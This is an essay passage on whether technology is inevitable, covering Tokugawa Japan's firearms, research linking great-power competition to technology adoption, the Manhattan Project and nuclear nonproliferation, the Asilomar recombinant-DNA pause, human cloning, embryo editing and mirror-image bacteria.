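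Lauro (2012), in *Displaying authority*, finds that from the end of the sixteenth century firearms appeared increasingly often away from the battlefield, in the pageantry of Tokugawa rule. According to MLIT's *Guns as Status Symbols*, the shogunate kept its own arsenals, and its gunsmiths made ornamental muskets that officials displayed at home. MLIT attributes guns' prestige to their rarity, which is hard to reconcile with the thousands of guns in villages unless the ministry means that expensive guns were rare. Neither source supports Dafoe's claim that Japan lost the technology, and village records even include requests to repair or replace broken guns.

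Japan still fell far behind Europe in firearms, and Dafoe's argument depends only on this weaker version of the story. Enomoto's evidence is about who owned guns and does not show that anyone was improving them. Most Japanese guns were still matchlocks in the early nineteenth century, long after European armies had changed to flintlocks.

The corrected history suits him better in one respect. Japanese lords adopted guns quickly while they were fighting each other. Once a single government had ended the fighting, they needed fewer guns and had little reason to develop better ones. When foreign warships arrived, Japan's rulers hurried to catch up. Competitive selection predicts all of this even if nobody decided to renounce firearms. But without such a decision, Japan is a poor example of a society that deliberately gave up a useful weapon, so Perrin's lesson for nuclear weapons loses most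 of its support.

The Japanese did manage to live with a great many guns and little private violence. Enomoto credits the new central state, which in 1610 threatened to wipe out any village that used weapons in a dispute over land or water. Lords and peasants also had an informal understanding that neither would shoot at the other, so protesters who brought guns to an uprising normally fired them only as signals. Villages decided who could have a gun. One refused to renew a man's permission because it judged him selfish, and gave the gun to someone people trusted. The effect of these rules is difficult to separate from that of peace itself, but they were choices about access that people made while taking the existence of guns for granted.

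### Two hundred years of railways, telephones and tractors

One country's history can't show how strongly competition affects technology in general. Milner and Solstad's *Technological Change and the International System* tests this effect on 20 technologies in nearly 160 countries between 1820 and 2008. It studies adoption because most countries get most of their technology from abroad.

They begin with a puzzle. New technology usually threatens somebody's business, and established firms lobby governments to block it. Why, then, do governments ever let it in? In their model, a government chooses a level of support for a new technology, *s*, between 0 and 1. Under the lobbying they assume, it picks the *s* that maximises

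3*V*(*s*; *τ*) + *g*_f(*s*) + *g*_c(*s*)

Here *g*_f is the technology's value to firms, which falls as *s* rises, and *g*_c is its value to consumers, which rises with *s*. *V* is the expected result of disputes with other countries. It counts three times because the government, firms and consumers would all suffer from losing a dispute. *τ* measures how competitive the world is, and equals the chance of a dispute divided by how widely countries differ in strength. When countries are closely matched, a little more technology is more likely to decide a dispute. A higher *τ* therefore makes each increase in *s* more valuable for defence, so the government supports more adoption, and even firms that dislike the technology have less reason to fight it.

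To measure competition, Milner and Solstad calculate each state's average share, *π*, of the world's population, urban population, military spending, soldiers, iron and steel production, and energy use. With *n* states, they define concentration as

√[(Σ*π*² − 1/*n*) / (1 − 1/*n*)]

The measure of concentration is 0 if all states are equally strong and 1 if one state has everything. Low concentration is treated as a sign of strong competition. Adoption is measured by the yearly change in the logarithm of units per person, such as telephones or kilometres of railway.

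When concentration is one standard deviation below its average (0.24 instead of 0.28), the expected rate of adoption is 5.6 per cent a year instead of 4.26, or about 31 per cent faster. At that rate, the use of a typical technology doubles in roughly 12 years instead of 16. The effect is about 20 per cent larger when Milner and Solstad leave out televisions and cash machines, which are of little help against a foreign enemy, as we would expect if governments are thinking about their rivals. They also find that past changes in concentration help predict later adoption, while past adoption does not help predict concentration.

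Sweden's railways illustrate the mechanism. Its parliament had rejected state funding for more than a quarter of a century, and some opponents warned that trains would spread cholera. Then the Crimean War broke out in October 1853, three months after Perry reached Japan. The fighting was more than a thousand miles away and nobody had attacked Sweden, but parliament soon voted for large public investments. Johan August Gripenstedt, who later became finance minister, compared railways to fortifications. By the early 1870s, railways took almost 15 per cent of government revenue. Swedish politicians had known for years that trains could move troops, so the war changed their minds by making the world look more dangerous.

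The statistics are less secure than they might seem from 80,000 observations. Concentration has only one value for the whole world in each year, so the study effectively compares 188 years, most of which closely resemble the years before and after. Milner and Solstad's standard errors for the country-level results allow for similarities within each country and technology over time, but not for worldwide events that affect every country in the same year, so those results may look more precise than they are. Concentration also overlaps with what it is supposed to explain, since countries with more technology make more steel and use more energy, though the result holds when Milner and Solstad remove steel and energy from the measure. They acknowledge that their tests establish an order in time rather than a cause.

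Even at face value, the finding gives limited support to the inevitability claim. It is better evidence that rivalry affects when countries adopt a technology than that it determines whether they do. Competition changed how fast countries adopted technologies that already existed. Milner and Solstad looked for a similar link with how fast people invented the 20 technologies and did not find one. Adoption also continued when power was concentrated, probably because people wanted telephones for reasons unrelated to war.

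### When competition leaves room for choice

Competitive selection is strongest when a new technology quickly gives a large advantage. Perry's steamships could move against the wind and bombard the shore, and Japan had nothing comparable. A slightly better musket might win a few more battles, but a state that ignored it would have years to notice and catch up. If the advantage is small or takes decades to build up, a society can put other priorities first, as Britain did with its local power stations.

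How easily rivals can reach one another also matters. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Dafoe, suggested that Japan could fall so far behind only because it was an island, and that on the steppes of Asia its rulers would have worried constantly about invasion. But how well the sea protected Japan depended on foreign ships, which kept improving while Japan's defences did not. In *No True Scotland*, criticalmaas argues that the unusual technological paths of some premodern societies should count as evidence, but asks how relevant they are to the modern era. Few countries today are as isolated as Tokugawa Japan was. However, Dafoe thinks that military competition has declined a great deal, although the fear of falling behind an adversary still has considerable influence in domestic politics.

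The third condition is whether rivals can bind one another, and Japan is a better example of this than either Perrin or Dafoe suggests. Before unification, a lord who stopped buying guns would have risked his domain. Afterwards, the shogunate could punish any lord who started a war, so no lord had to trust his neighbours' good intentions. It even told some lords how many guns to keep ready for its own use. This arrangement ended the arms race inside Japan for more than two centuries, but the shogunate could not enforce its rules on the United States, and competition returned from abroad.

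Milner and Solstad describe something similar between countries, where a few states that hold most of the power can more easily agree to keep a technology from everyone else, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear technology. They think this matters most for advanced technologies, such as the machines used to build chipmaking equipment. They did not test this idea, because governments rarely tried to restrict most of the technologies in their data. If they are right, an industry with a few leading companies and a few suppliers may be easier to restrain than their average result suggests, provided someone can hold all the companies to the same rule.

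A dominant power can also impose restraint by force. The arrival of an American fleet in 1853 gave Japan a reason to arm. After 1945, the American-led occupation disarmed Japan's civilians, and the authorities collected almost 400,000 rifles and 900,000 Japanese swords within months. Japan's strict gun laws date from this occupation.

### What the delay was worth

Dafoe says he picked Japan because it is an unusually clean case. This makes it a good example of how competition can end a society's independence of choice, but a poor guide to how often that happens. Measuring the frequency would require counting the societies that fell behind and were never forced to catch up, as well as those that were.

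The fact that the delay ended doesn't settle whether it was worthwhile. Between the uprising at Amakusa and Perry's arrival, people in Japan lived for about 215 years without a major war, and most of those who benefited died before the peace ended. Because of the delay, their descendants had to negotiate with Perry from a position of weakness and then rebuild their country in a hurry. The answer depends on how one weighs two centuries of peace against that later danger.

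After American warships arrived in 1853, competition made some form of military modernisation very hard for Japan to avoid. But it still left open who would carry it out and under what kind of government, and Japanese factions fought over those questions for 15 years.

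## The atomic bomb and its limited spread

People who call nuclear weapons inevitable may mean that somebody was bound to invent them, or that the weapons were bound to spread to every country that could make them. Barnett and colleagues treat these claims as one when they use the bomb as evidence that people cannot give up a technology that has no substitute. Within months of one another, physicists in several countries saw that a bomb might be possible, which supports the claim about invention. But more than eighty years after the first test, only nine of the world's nearly 200 states have nuclear weapons.

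### From fission to the Manhattan Project

In Berlin in December 1938, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann bombarded uranium with neutrons and found barium, a much lighter element, among the products. Lise Meitner, a physicist who had worked with them until she fled the Nazis, realised with her nephew Otto Frisch that uranium nuclei were splitting. Other physicists soon showed that each split, or fission, released energy and more neutrons, which could split further nuclei in a chain reaction. Within a year and a half, according to the historian Mark Walker, physicists knew of two possible explosives. One was uranium-235, a rare form of uranium. The other was plutonium, a new element that forms after the common form of uranium absorbs a neutron.

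Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, detected the extra neutrons in his own experiments and thought of a bomb in February 1939. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he says he tried to push the idea out of his mind, but worried that German scientists might not share his scruples. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, had the same fear. He drafted a letter warning President Roosevelt that a chain reaction in uranium might lead to extremely powerful bombs, and Albert Einstein signed it in August 1939.

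The letter had little immediate effect. Roosevelt appointed a committee, which began with a budget of $6,000. The Americans became serious only in 1941, after a British committee estimated that about ten kilograms of uranium-235 might be enough for a bomb. The army took charge in the summer of 1942. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion and employed more than 120,000 people at its peak.

Physicists had good reasons to think a German bomb was likely. Germans had discovered fission, and many of the project's scientists were refugees who had studied under the people they now feared. In September 1939 the German army took over the country's uranium research and released physicists from military service to work on it, as Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb* recounts.

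The Americans knew almost nothing about what the German physicists were doing, so they judged German progress by their own. In June 1942, Arthur Compton, who directed the plutonium research in Chicago, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they should be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American bombs would be ready. He probably believed this, but the belief also suited him because he wanted his own project to move faster.

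### Germany drops out

The Germans had in fact just decided not to try. In the winter of 1941–42, their army concluded that uranium research could not affect the outcome of the war and handed it to a civilian council. The scientists, who now risked being sent to fight at the front, needed to persuade the government that their work was important. Walker says that Werner Heisenberg, their leading physicist, told officials that the new explosives would be unimaginably powerful. He also argued that Germany had to continue its research because the Americans were probably doing the same.

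In June 1942 Heisenberg met Albert Speer, the armaments minister. Speer left believing that a bomb would take at least two years even with the government's full support, according to the American Nuclear Museum. The government kept funding reactor research on a modest scale but never ordered a bomb. The Max Planck Society's *German nuclear scientists express doubts about the feasibility of an atomic bomb* attributes this to Heisenberg's scepticism at the meeting, though the army had reached much the same conclusion months earlier. Until that summer Germany and the United States had achieved similar results. Then the Americans built factories, while the Germans never managed to separate uranium-235 or get a reactor running.

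By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that Germany had no serious bomb project, partly because its agents could follow Heisenberg's movements so easily. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he could not accept this as final while any doubt remained. By that standard, a lack of evidence for a German bomb was never a reason to slow down. In late November 1944, the scientific leader of a mission that followed the Allied armies into Europe concluded from German documents and laboratories that Germany had no atomic bomb and was unlikely to have one soon. Groves still seems to have had some doubts until the following spring.

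### How much later might the bomb have come?

The Americans might not have hurried if they had had better information in 1942, and it is hard to say how much later the first bomb would have come. The Soviet Union tested one in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. But all four already knew that a bomb would work, and Soviet spies had obtained a description of the American plutonium design, so these dates probably make the task look easier than it would have been for whoever went first. A peacetime legislature would also have had to spend a fortune without knowing whether a bomb would work. On the other hand, governments would have wanted reactors for electricity and submarines anyway, and reactors produce plutonium. The 1950s seem a reasonable guess for a first bomb, though the 1960s would not be very surprising.

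Even a short delay would have mattered a great deal. The Americans tested their first bomb on 16 July 1945 and destroyed Hiroshima three weeks later. If the project had run a year late, the war with Japan would probably have ended differently, and historians still dispute whether more people or fewer would have died. A later bomb would not necessarily have made the world safer, because the United States and the Soviet Union might have built their first bombs at about the same time, in the middle of the Cold War.

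### Those who left and those who stayed

Rotblat had persuaded himself in 1939 that the Allies needed a bomb only to deter Hitler from using one. He reached Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory in New Mexico, in early 1944. He soon saw that building a bomb took an enormous effort even for the Americans, whose industry was intact, so the Germans were unlikely to succeed. He stayed in case they found a shortcut. Rotblat recalls in *Rotblat Account* that in March, Groves remarked over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then America's allies. At the end of the year, Rotblat learned that Germany had given up its project. He resigned and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

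Almost all of Rotblat's colleagues stayed. The reason they gave him most often was curiosity about whether their calculations were right, and they thought they should join the debate about using the bomb only after the test. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Some agreed with Rotblat but feared for their careers. He thought most of the scientists had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let other people decide how to use it. He wrote this forty years later and was hardly neutral about people who had made the opposite choice, but his colleagues had given him several of these reasons themselves.

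A group in Chicago tried to influence how the government would use the bomb. Byers (2002) writes in *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* that as the war turned in 1943 and the fear of a German bomb faded, many project scientists began to fear what would come after the war. In June 1945, seven of them, led by the refugee physicist James Franck, sent the government the Franck Report. They argued that the United States could not keep its monopoly for more than a few years, because scientists elsewhere knew the basic facts and would work out the rest.

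The Franck group therefore accepted that other countries would get the bomb, but still thought American choices mattered. They thought a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust governments would need to agree on international control. They recommended first demonstrating the bomb to representatives of other nations, in a desert or on a barren island. Within days, four senior scientists advising the government, including Compton, reported that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war.

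The panel may have been right about that. But the Franck group made its case only five weeks before the first test, when the factories were running and officials had already discussed which cities to attack. The scientists probably had more influence in 1942, when the project still needed to recruit them. People who put off a moral question until a technology is ready for use may raise it after others have already made the decision.

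### "If I don't, someone else will"

Rotblat started work on the bomb because he feared that less scrupulous people would build it first. The replaceability argument goes further, and concludes from "someone else will" that taking part makes no difference. (Founders of AI laboratories have used it too.)

The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known example in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George has a doctorate in chemistry but cannot find work, and he has poor health and small children. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that studies chemical and biological weapons. When George says he opposes such weapons, the older man replies that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that if he refuses, the job will go to someone without such scruples, who will probably push the research harder.

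Someone who judges acts only by their results seems bound to tell George to take the job. Williams accepted the facts of the story but thought this answer was wrong, because it treats George's deepest convictions as one more thing to weigh and ignores the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves. A critic can reply that George would be protecting his own conscience while leaving the weapons' future victims worse off. This objection is serious if the older chemist is right about the replacement, so it matters how often people in his position are right.

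Jonathan Glover's *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) separates the claim that someone else will do the same thing from the claim that one person's contribution is too small to matter. To test the second claim, Glover imagined a hundred villagers, each with a bowl of a hundred beans, and a hundred armed bandits who each steal one bowl. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. No bandit now makes a difference that any villager could notice, but the villagers go just as hungry. Each worker on a project with more than 120,000 employees could likewise claim that their own contribution was too small to matter.

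The claim about replacements needs a different test. Let *H* be the harm that follows if I take a job, *H*′ the harm that follows if someone else takes it, and *q* the chance that someone else does. Let *S* be any further harm that my refusal prevents by changing what other people do. Refusing then prevents

*H* − *qH*′ + *S*

If an equally able replacement is certain to start at once, and nobody changes their behaviour because I refused, the result is zero and the argument is correct. In George's case *H*′ is larger than *H*, so refusing does more harm than accepting unless *S* makes up the difference. If the replacement would be slower, less talented or more willing to accept safeguards, *H*′ will often be smaller than *H*, and refusing then does some good.

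Rotblat's departure from Los Alamos in 1944 probably had almost no effect. The project had plenty of other physicists, and they tested the bomb less than seven months after he left. His example might have influenced some of them, but the head of intelligence insisted that he tell nobody why he was leaving. They agreed to say that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. His departure therefore gave his colleagues no reason to consider leaving too. He had more influence later, when he could speak freely and helped to found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met to discuss nuclear weapons.

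The argument fails for the American government, because in 1942 no other country was going to build a bomb before the war ended. Germany had stopped trying to build one, Britain could not afford the factories, and the Soviet Union was fighting for survival. Over the years that mattered, *q* was close to zero. Officials could not have known this in 1942, but by 1944 they had much better evidence.

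One side's actions can also raise *q*, because the other side draws conclusions from them. Heisenberg used the likelihood of American research to keep German research going, just as Compton used the likelihood of a German bomb to speed up American research. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing papers on fission, inferred that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb, and urged Stalin to start a Soviet project. In such a race, "someone else will" can become true because everyone believes it. If one side had announced that it was stopping, the others could not have checked.

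### Nine states instead of twenty-five

President Kennedy said at a press conference in March 1963 that without a treaty to ban nuclear tests, there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four (Kennedy, 1963, *The President's News Conference*). He could imagine a president in the 1970s facing a world in which 15, 20 or 25 countries had the bomb. He was warning about what would happen if diplomacy failed, so he could have been right even though it did not happen.

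In an earlier forecast, as a candidate in 1960, Kennedy said there were signs that 10, 15 or 20 nations would have a nuclear capacity by the end of 1964, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *JFK on Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation* (2003). When China tested its first bomb in October 1964, it became only the fifth nuclear power. Governments did not sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) until 1968, so the treaty cannot explain the shortfall. Either Kennedy overestimated how many countries wanted the bomb, or he was counting countries that could have built one and chose not to.

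The warhead totals below are estimates by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, or SIPRI (2026), and include retired warheads that still exist.

| State | First test | Position under the NPT | Warheads, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | Recognised nuclear state | 5,042 |
| Russia (Soviet Union until 1991) | 1949 | Recognised nuclear state | 5,420 |
| United Kingdom | 1952 | Recognised nuclear state | 225 |
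| France | 1960 | Recognised nuclear state | 370 |
| China | 1964 | Recognised nuclear state | 620 |
| India | 1974 | Never joined | 190 |
| Pakistan | 1998 | Never joined | 170 |
| North Korea | 2006 | Announced its withdrawal in 2003 | 60 |
| Israel | None acknowledged | Never joined | 90 |

South Africa also built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the weapons left on their territory when the Soviet Union broke up. If Israel had a bomb by the late 1960s, as most historians think, then six states acquired one in the 25 years before the NPT came into force in 1970, and only four more have in the 56 years since.

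### Why the bomb did not spread further

A bomb needs uranium-235 or plutonium, and making either takes large, specialised plants. This slowed every country that tried to build a bomb. But North Korea succeeded, though it is one of the poorest countries in the world. Japan, Germany and the Netherlands are rich and have the industry to enrich uranium, but they have not built a bomb. Technical difficulty therefore cannot explain why they have not.

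The United States has promised to protect many of those countries. West Germany promised not to make nuclear weapons as part of the agreement that let it join NATO, and the United States then stationed its own there. At the same press conference in 1963, Kennedy described a proposal for a shared NATO nuclear force. He said the Americans did not need it but were offering it because Europeans wanted more security. The allies never created that force, but American nuclear bombs are still in Europe. A protector can also withhold its protection, and in the 1970s the United States used South Korea's dependence on that protection to make it abandon a weapons programme. Yet Sweden, which was neutral, gave up its own programme in the 1960s without any formal guarantee.

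Barnett and colleagues could count an American security guarantee as a substitute for having a bomb, which would fit their rule that restraint works only where substitutes exist. But if so, governments created that substitute deliberately, through decades of diplomacy and at considerable expense.

Supplier countries agreed to restrict nuclear exports after India's 1974 test, which used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Pakistan got round the restrictions with designs for enrichment machines that one of its engineers, A. Q. Khan, had taken from the Netherlands. His network later sold the technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. Controls can make a programme slower and more expensive, but they work less well once someone has the designs and is willing to sell them.

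Under the NPT, members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections, while the five recognised nuclear states promise to pursue disarmament. The inspections help solve the problem Groves had, because a government that can check on its neighbour does not have to assume the worst. But the inspections are far from perfect. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while it was a member of the treaty, and inspectors learned its true extent only after the 1991 Gulf War.

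Scholars can separate these causes only partly. Only ten states have ever built a bomb, and most countries that held back had several reasons at once. West Germany, for example, had an American guarantee, a promise to its allies and, later, membership of the NPT. Countries that never wanted a bomb were the most willing to join the NPT, so a simple comparison of members and non-members exaggerates the treaty's effect. Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016) tried to correct for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* and still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

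Sanctions create the opposite problem. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Nicholas Miller argues that they look ineffective because the countries most afraid of American sanctions never start a programme, so the United States imposes them mainly on countries willing to endure them. These studies make it hard to believe that policy had no effect, but neither shows how many of Kennedy's 25 states each policy kept from getting the bomb.

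### The treaties in 2026

The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads at the peak in the mid-1980s. In January 2026 it had 12,187. That was 54 fewer than a year earlier. The number of retired warheads fell by 185, but the number available for use rose by 131, partly because SIPRI revised its estimate for Russia. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, expect that states may soon add new warheads faster than Russia and the United States dismantle old ones.

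New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. The president of the UN General Assembly said this left strategic arsenals without binding limits for the first time since 1972, according to UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026). Another treaty bans nuclear weapons altogether and has 75 members, but none of the nine nuclear states has joined.

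The NPT is still in force, but in May 2026 its members ended a review conference without an agreed document for the third time in a row. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that a major obstacle was a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on keeping it. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on Iranian nuclear sites that were under international safeguards. Before the conference, its secretary-general, Christopher King, warned that after another failure the treaty might not collapse overnight but could unravel over time, according to The Straits Times' *Crunch nuclear proliferation meeting at UN amid raging global wars*.

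A government without nuclear weapons could take the attacks on Iran as a warning not to start a weapons programme, or it could conclude that inspections offer no protection and only a finished bomb would. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) quotes the institute's director, Karim Haggag, as saying that influential people, including some world leaders, already recommend nuclear weapons as a guarantee against attack.

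## Gene splicing, human cloning and embryo editing

The Franck group made its case about the bomb five weeks before the first test. In the 1970s, molecular biologists acted at an earlier stage, pausing the experiments that worried them while these were still being planned. People who doubt that technology is inevitable often cite that pause. They also cite human cloning, which nobody has credibly claimed to have done even though biologists cloned a sheep thirty years ago. These are probably the best examples of people leaving a technology alone, but how much they show depends on how strongly people were tempted to pursue it.

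### A pause of seven months

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a doctoral student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University, was preparing to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. When she described her plan on a summer course, her teacher, Robert Pollack, urged Berg to stop the work in case bacteria carrying cancer genes escaped and spread. Berg saw no real danger at first, as Yi (2025) recounts in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, but Mertz decided not to go ahead.

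Two years later another of Berg's students, John Morrow, worked with Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer to copy frog DNA inside bacteria. Morrow had picked a gene that was unlikely to alarm anyone, but if bacteria could copy a frog's genes, they could probably copy a dangerous virus's too. In July 1974 Berg and others, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would have joined genes from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria.

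In February 1975, more than 140 scientists from 13 countries met at Asilomar, California, to decide whether to end the pause. They agreed that most of the work should go ahead with precautions. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment. The lowest required researchers to wear laboratory coats and not eat or smoke at work, while the highest required them to work behind airlocks and shower on the way out. For riskier work, they also had to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The scientists continued to defer a few experiments, such as those with the genes of highly dangerous germs.

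They wanted the standards to be strictest at first and to change as people learned more. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of this research, turned the recommendations into detailed guidelines in June 1976. Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, describes how the NIH later relaxed them. By 1978 the rules seemed unnecessarily strict, and the NIH added a procedure for amending them. It lowered the containment requirements twice in 1980. In July 1981 it exempted experiments with the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* that about 80 per cent of studies used. Some scientists wanted to make the remaining rules voluntary, but in 1982 the NIH's advisory committee voted 17 to 3 for a version that still bound every institution with NIH funding.

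Congress considered a dozen bills on gene splicing between 1976 and 1979 and passed none. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, the NIH's director preferred guidelines to laws partly because guidelines were easier to revise. Companies without federal money could legally ignore the guidelines, but Johnson reports that most chose to follow them.

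Three decades of experiments produced no new epidemic. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) concludes that the scientists at Asilomar greatly overstated the danger. But nobody could have known that in 1974, and researchers found out by doing the experiments under precautions that they could later drop. If the danger had been real, waiting seven months to discover it in a sealed laboratory would have been worthwhile. The advisory committee continued its work after the original fear had faded. In 1983 it agreed to help the NIH consider the next problem, the transfer of DNA into human patients, as *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing* describes.

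Thierry (2026), a doctoral researcher at Cardiff University, includes Asilomar in a social-media thread about technologies that societies "stopped" or "shrank down to a niche". Gene splicing is a poor example of either, since it became the basis of an industry. The scientists delayed it long enough to write rules and never tried to give it up. This history is consistent with the narrow claim that the capability was bound to arrive.

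### The race to make insulin

The rules did affect how the technology developed and who profited. In November 1974, four months after Cohen and Boyer signed the letter asking for a pause, Stanford applied for a patent on their method. Boyer co-founded a company, Genentech, in 1976 and was soon competing with two other groups to make human insulin in bacteria.

The NIH guidelines required anyone who copied the natural human gene to work in a laboratory with the highest security level. One of Boyer's rivals, Walter Gilbert of Harvard, ended up working on rat genes in such a laboratory in Britain. Another group, at the University of California, San Francisco, used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. They discovered the breach in February 1977 and kept working with the results for a time before destroying them. A writer who spent three months in Boyer's laboratory thought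 it seemed "almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

Genentech got around the restriction by hiring chemists to build an insulin gene from scratch. The guidelines were strict about natural DNA because it might contain unknown viruses. One of the chemists, Arthur Riggs, later said the controversy had influenced this change of plan. In 1978 Genentech's bacteria produced human insulin, and the drug company Eli Lilly signed a contract with the company. Yi argues that someone else might have made human insulin first if the Asilomar meeting had never happened.

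Diabetics already had insulin from pigs and cattle, and insulin made by bacteria would have arrived before long under almost any rules. Yet even with eager investors and the prospect of a quick payoff, a few pages of guidelines influenced which method succeeded and which company got rich. The breach in San Francisco also shows that voluntary restraint can fail, because within a year of the first guidelines, competition had led some capable scientists to treat them carelessly.

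### A sheep, two monkeys and no people

David Baltimore opened the Asilomar meeting by ruling out discussion of human genetic engineering, because it would distract people from laboratory safety. The subject became harder to avoid after the birth of Dolly the sheep in July 1996. Scientists near Edinburgh had taken the nucleus of a cell from an adult ewe's udder and put it into an egg whose own nucleus they had removed. Dolly was the only lamb born from the 277 eggs they made this way.

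Britain outlawed the cloning of babies in 2001, and dozens of other countries have done the same. The United States has no federal ban, but several states have their own. At the United Nations, France and Germany proposed a treaty against cloning babies in 2001, and hardly any government disagreed with its aim. But some governments also wanted to ban therapeutic cloning, in which researchers make cloned embryos for medical research without implanting them in a womb. In November 2003 a committee voted 80 to 79 to postpone the question for two years, according to the United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning*.

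The treaty effort never recovered, and in March 2005 the General Assembly instead adopted a non-binding declaration against all forms of human cloning "incompatible with human dignity", by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. The United Nations record of the debate shows no serious disagreement about cloned babies. China, India and France all voted against the declaration but repeated that they opposed cloned babies. Britain's representative blamed the failure to agree a binding ban on cloned babies, which everyone supported, on governments that refused to let others permit therapeutic cloning.

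In December 2002, Clonaid, a company linked to a religious movement that believes extraterrestrials created human life, announced the birth of a cloned girl but never produced any evidence. Thierry observes that there is still no credible case of a human clone. Someone could have made one in secret, but a clinic could not sell cloning to many people and keep it secret.

We should be careful about how much credit we give the bans. Biologists cloned mice, cattle and dogs within a decade of Dolly, but primates were much harder. It took until January 2018 for a team in Shanghai to report two healthy macaques, Zhong Zhong and Hua Hua, cloned by Dolly's method. The team had used fetal cells, with 21 surrogate mothers. When it tried cells from adult monkeys, with 42 surrogates, two babies were born and both soon died. A doctor who attempted the same with people would have to expect many miscarriages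 and probably some dead infants. So for the first twenty years after Dolly, the world mostly refrained from something it couldn't do safely. But the bans also discouraged people from learning how to do it, so the technical and legal obstacles are not entirely separate.

### The edited children

Editing an embryo's genes is technically much easier than cloning a person. CRISPR, a tool developed in 2012, lets biologists cut DNA at a place they choose. A person whose genes were edited as an early embryo can pass the change to their children. *Trust in Science* notes that the debate about embryo editing began much as the one about gene splicing had. Scientists talked informally, published a call for a ban on some uses, then held a conference. Baltimore, who had helped organise Asilomar, chaired the new conference in December 2015. Its organisers said it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy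 with an edited embryo until the method was safe and society broadly agreed to it.

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced that he had nevertheless edited the embryos of twin girls to disable the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. The father had HIV, but fertility clinics could already prevent a father from passing on the virus by washing his sperm, so the editing exposed the girls to unknown risks for very little medical benefit. Baltimore called it a failure of self-regulation by scientists. In December 2019, after a third edited child had been born, a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan. China has since made it a crime to implant an edited or cloned human embryo.

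One determined scientist was enough to break the norm, and nobody stopped him in time. But hardly anyone copied him, which matters more for the question of inevitability. Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist, said in 2019 that he wanted to edit embryos for deaf couples, but he did not go through with it. By the end of 2025, no one else had announced the birth of a gene-edited baby.

That restraint may not last. Although three organisations representing gene-therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year international moratorium in May 2025, two American start-ups said later that year that they wanted to develop embryo editing to prevent inherited disease. Preventive had raised about $30 million, and Manhattan Genomics had originally called itself the Manhattan Project. Both said they would study safety first. Congress forbids the American drug regulator to consider applications for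 trials that would produce edited babies, so the companies would need to get that rule changed or go abroad.

### Bacteria that nobody has made

Biologists have also tried to stop a technology before it exists. The proteins in every known organism consist almost entirely of "left-handed" building blocks, and DNA contains "right-handed" sugars. Chemists can already make mirror images of some of these molecules, and in principle somebody could eventually build a whole bacterium from mirror-image molecules.

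In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror-image bacteria. Immune systems recognise many germs by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to notice a mirror-image bacterium. The viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check might also be unable to attack it. The scientists thought such a bacterium was at least a decade away, and recommended that nobody create one without strong evidence that it would be safe. Some of them had hoped to build mirror cells themselves but gave up that goal.

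Scientists discussed the warning at meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. None of this is legally binding. The main disagreement is about where research should stop. Mirror-image molecules may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and chemists who make them want to continue that work. But some of the same steps, such as building a mirror version of the machinery that makes proteins, would also bring scientists closer to making a living mirror-image cell.

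### Was there anything to resist?

A determinist can answer that none of these refusals meant giving up very much. Barnett and colleagues make this argument about human cloning, because its benefits would have come slowly. In other cases, the determinist can say that people had a good substitute, the benefits would have come slowly, or hardly anyone wanted to buy the technology.

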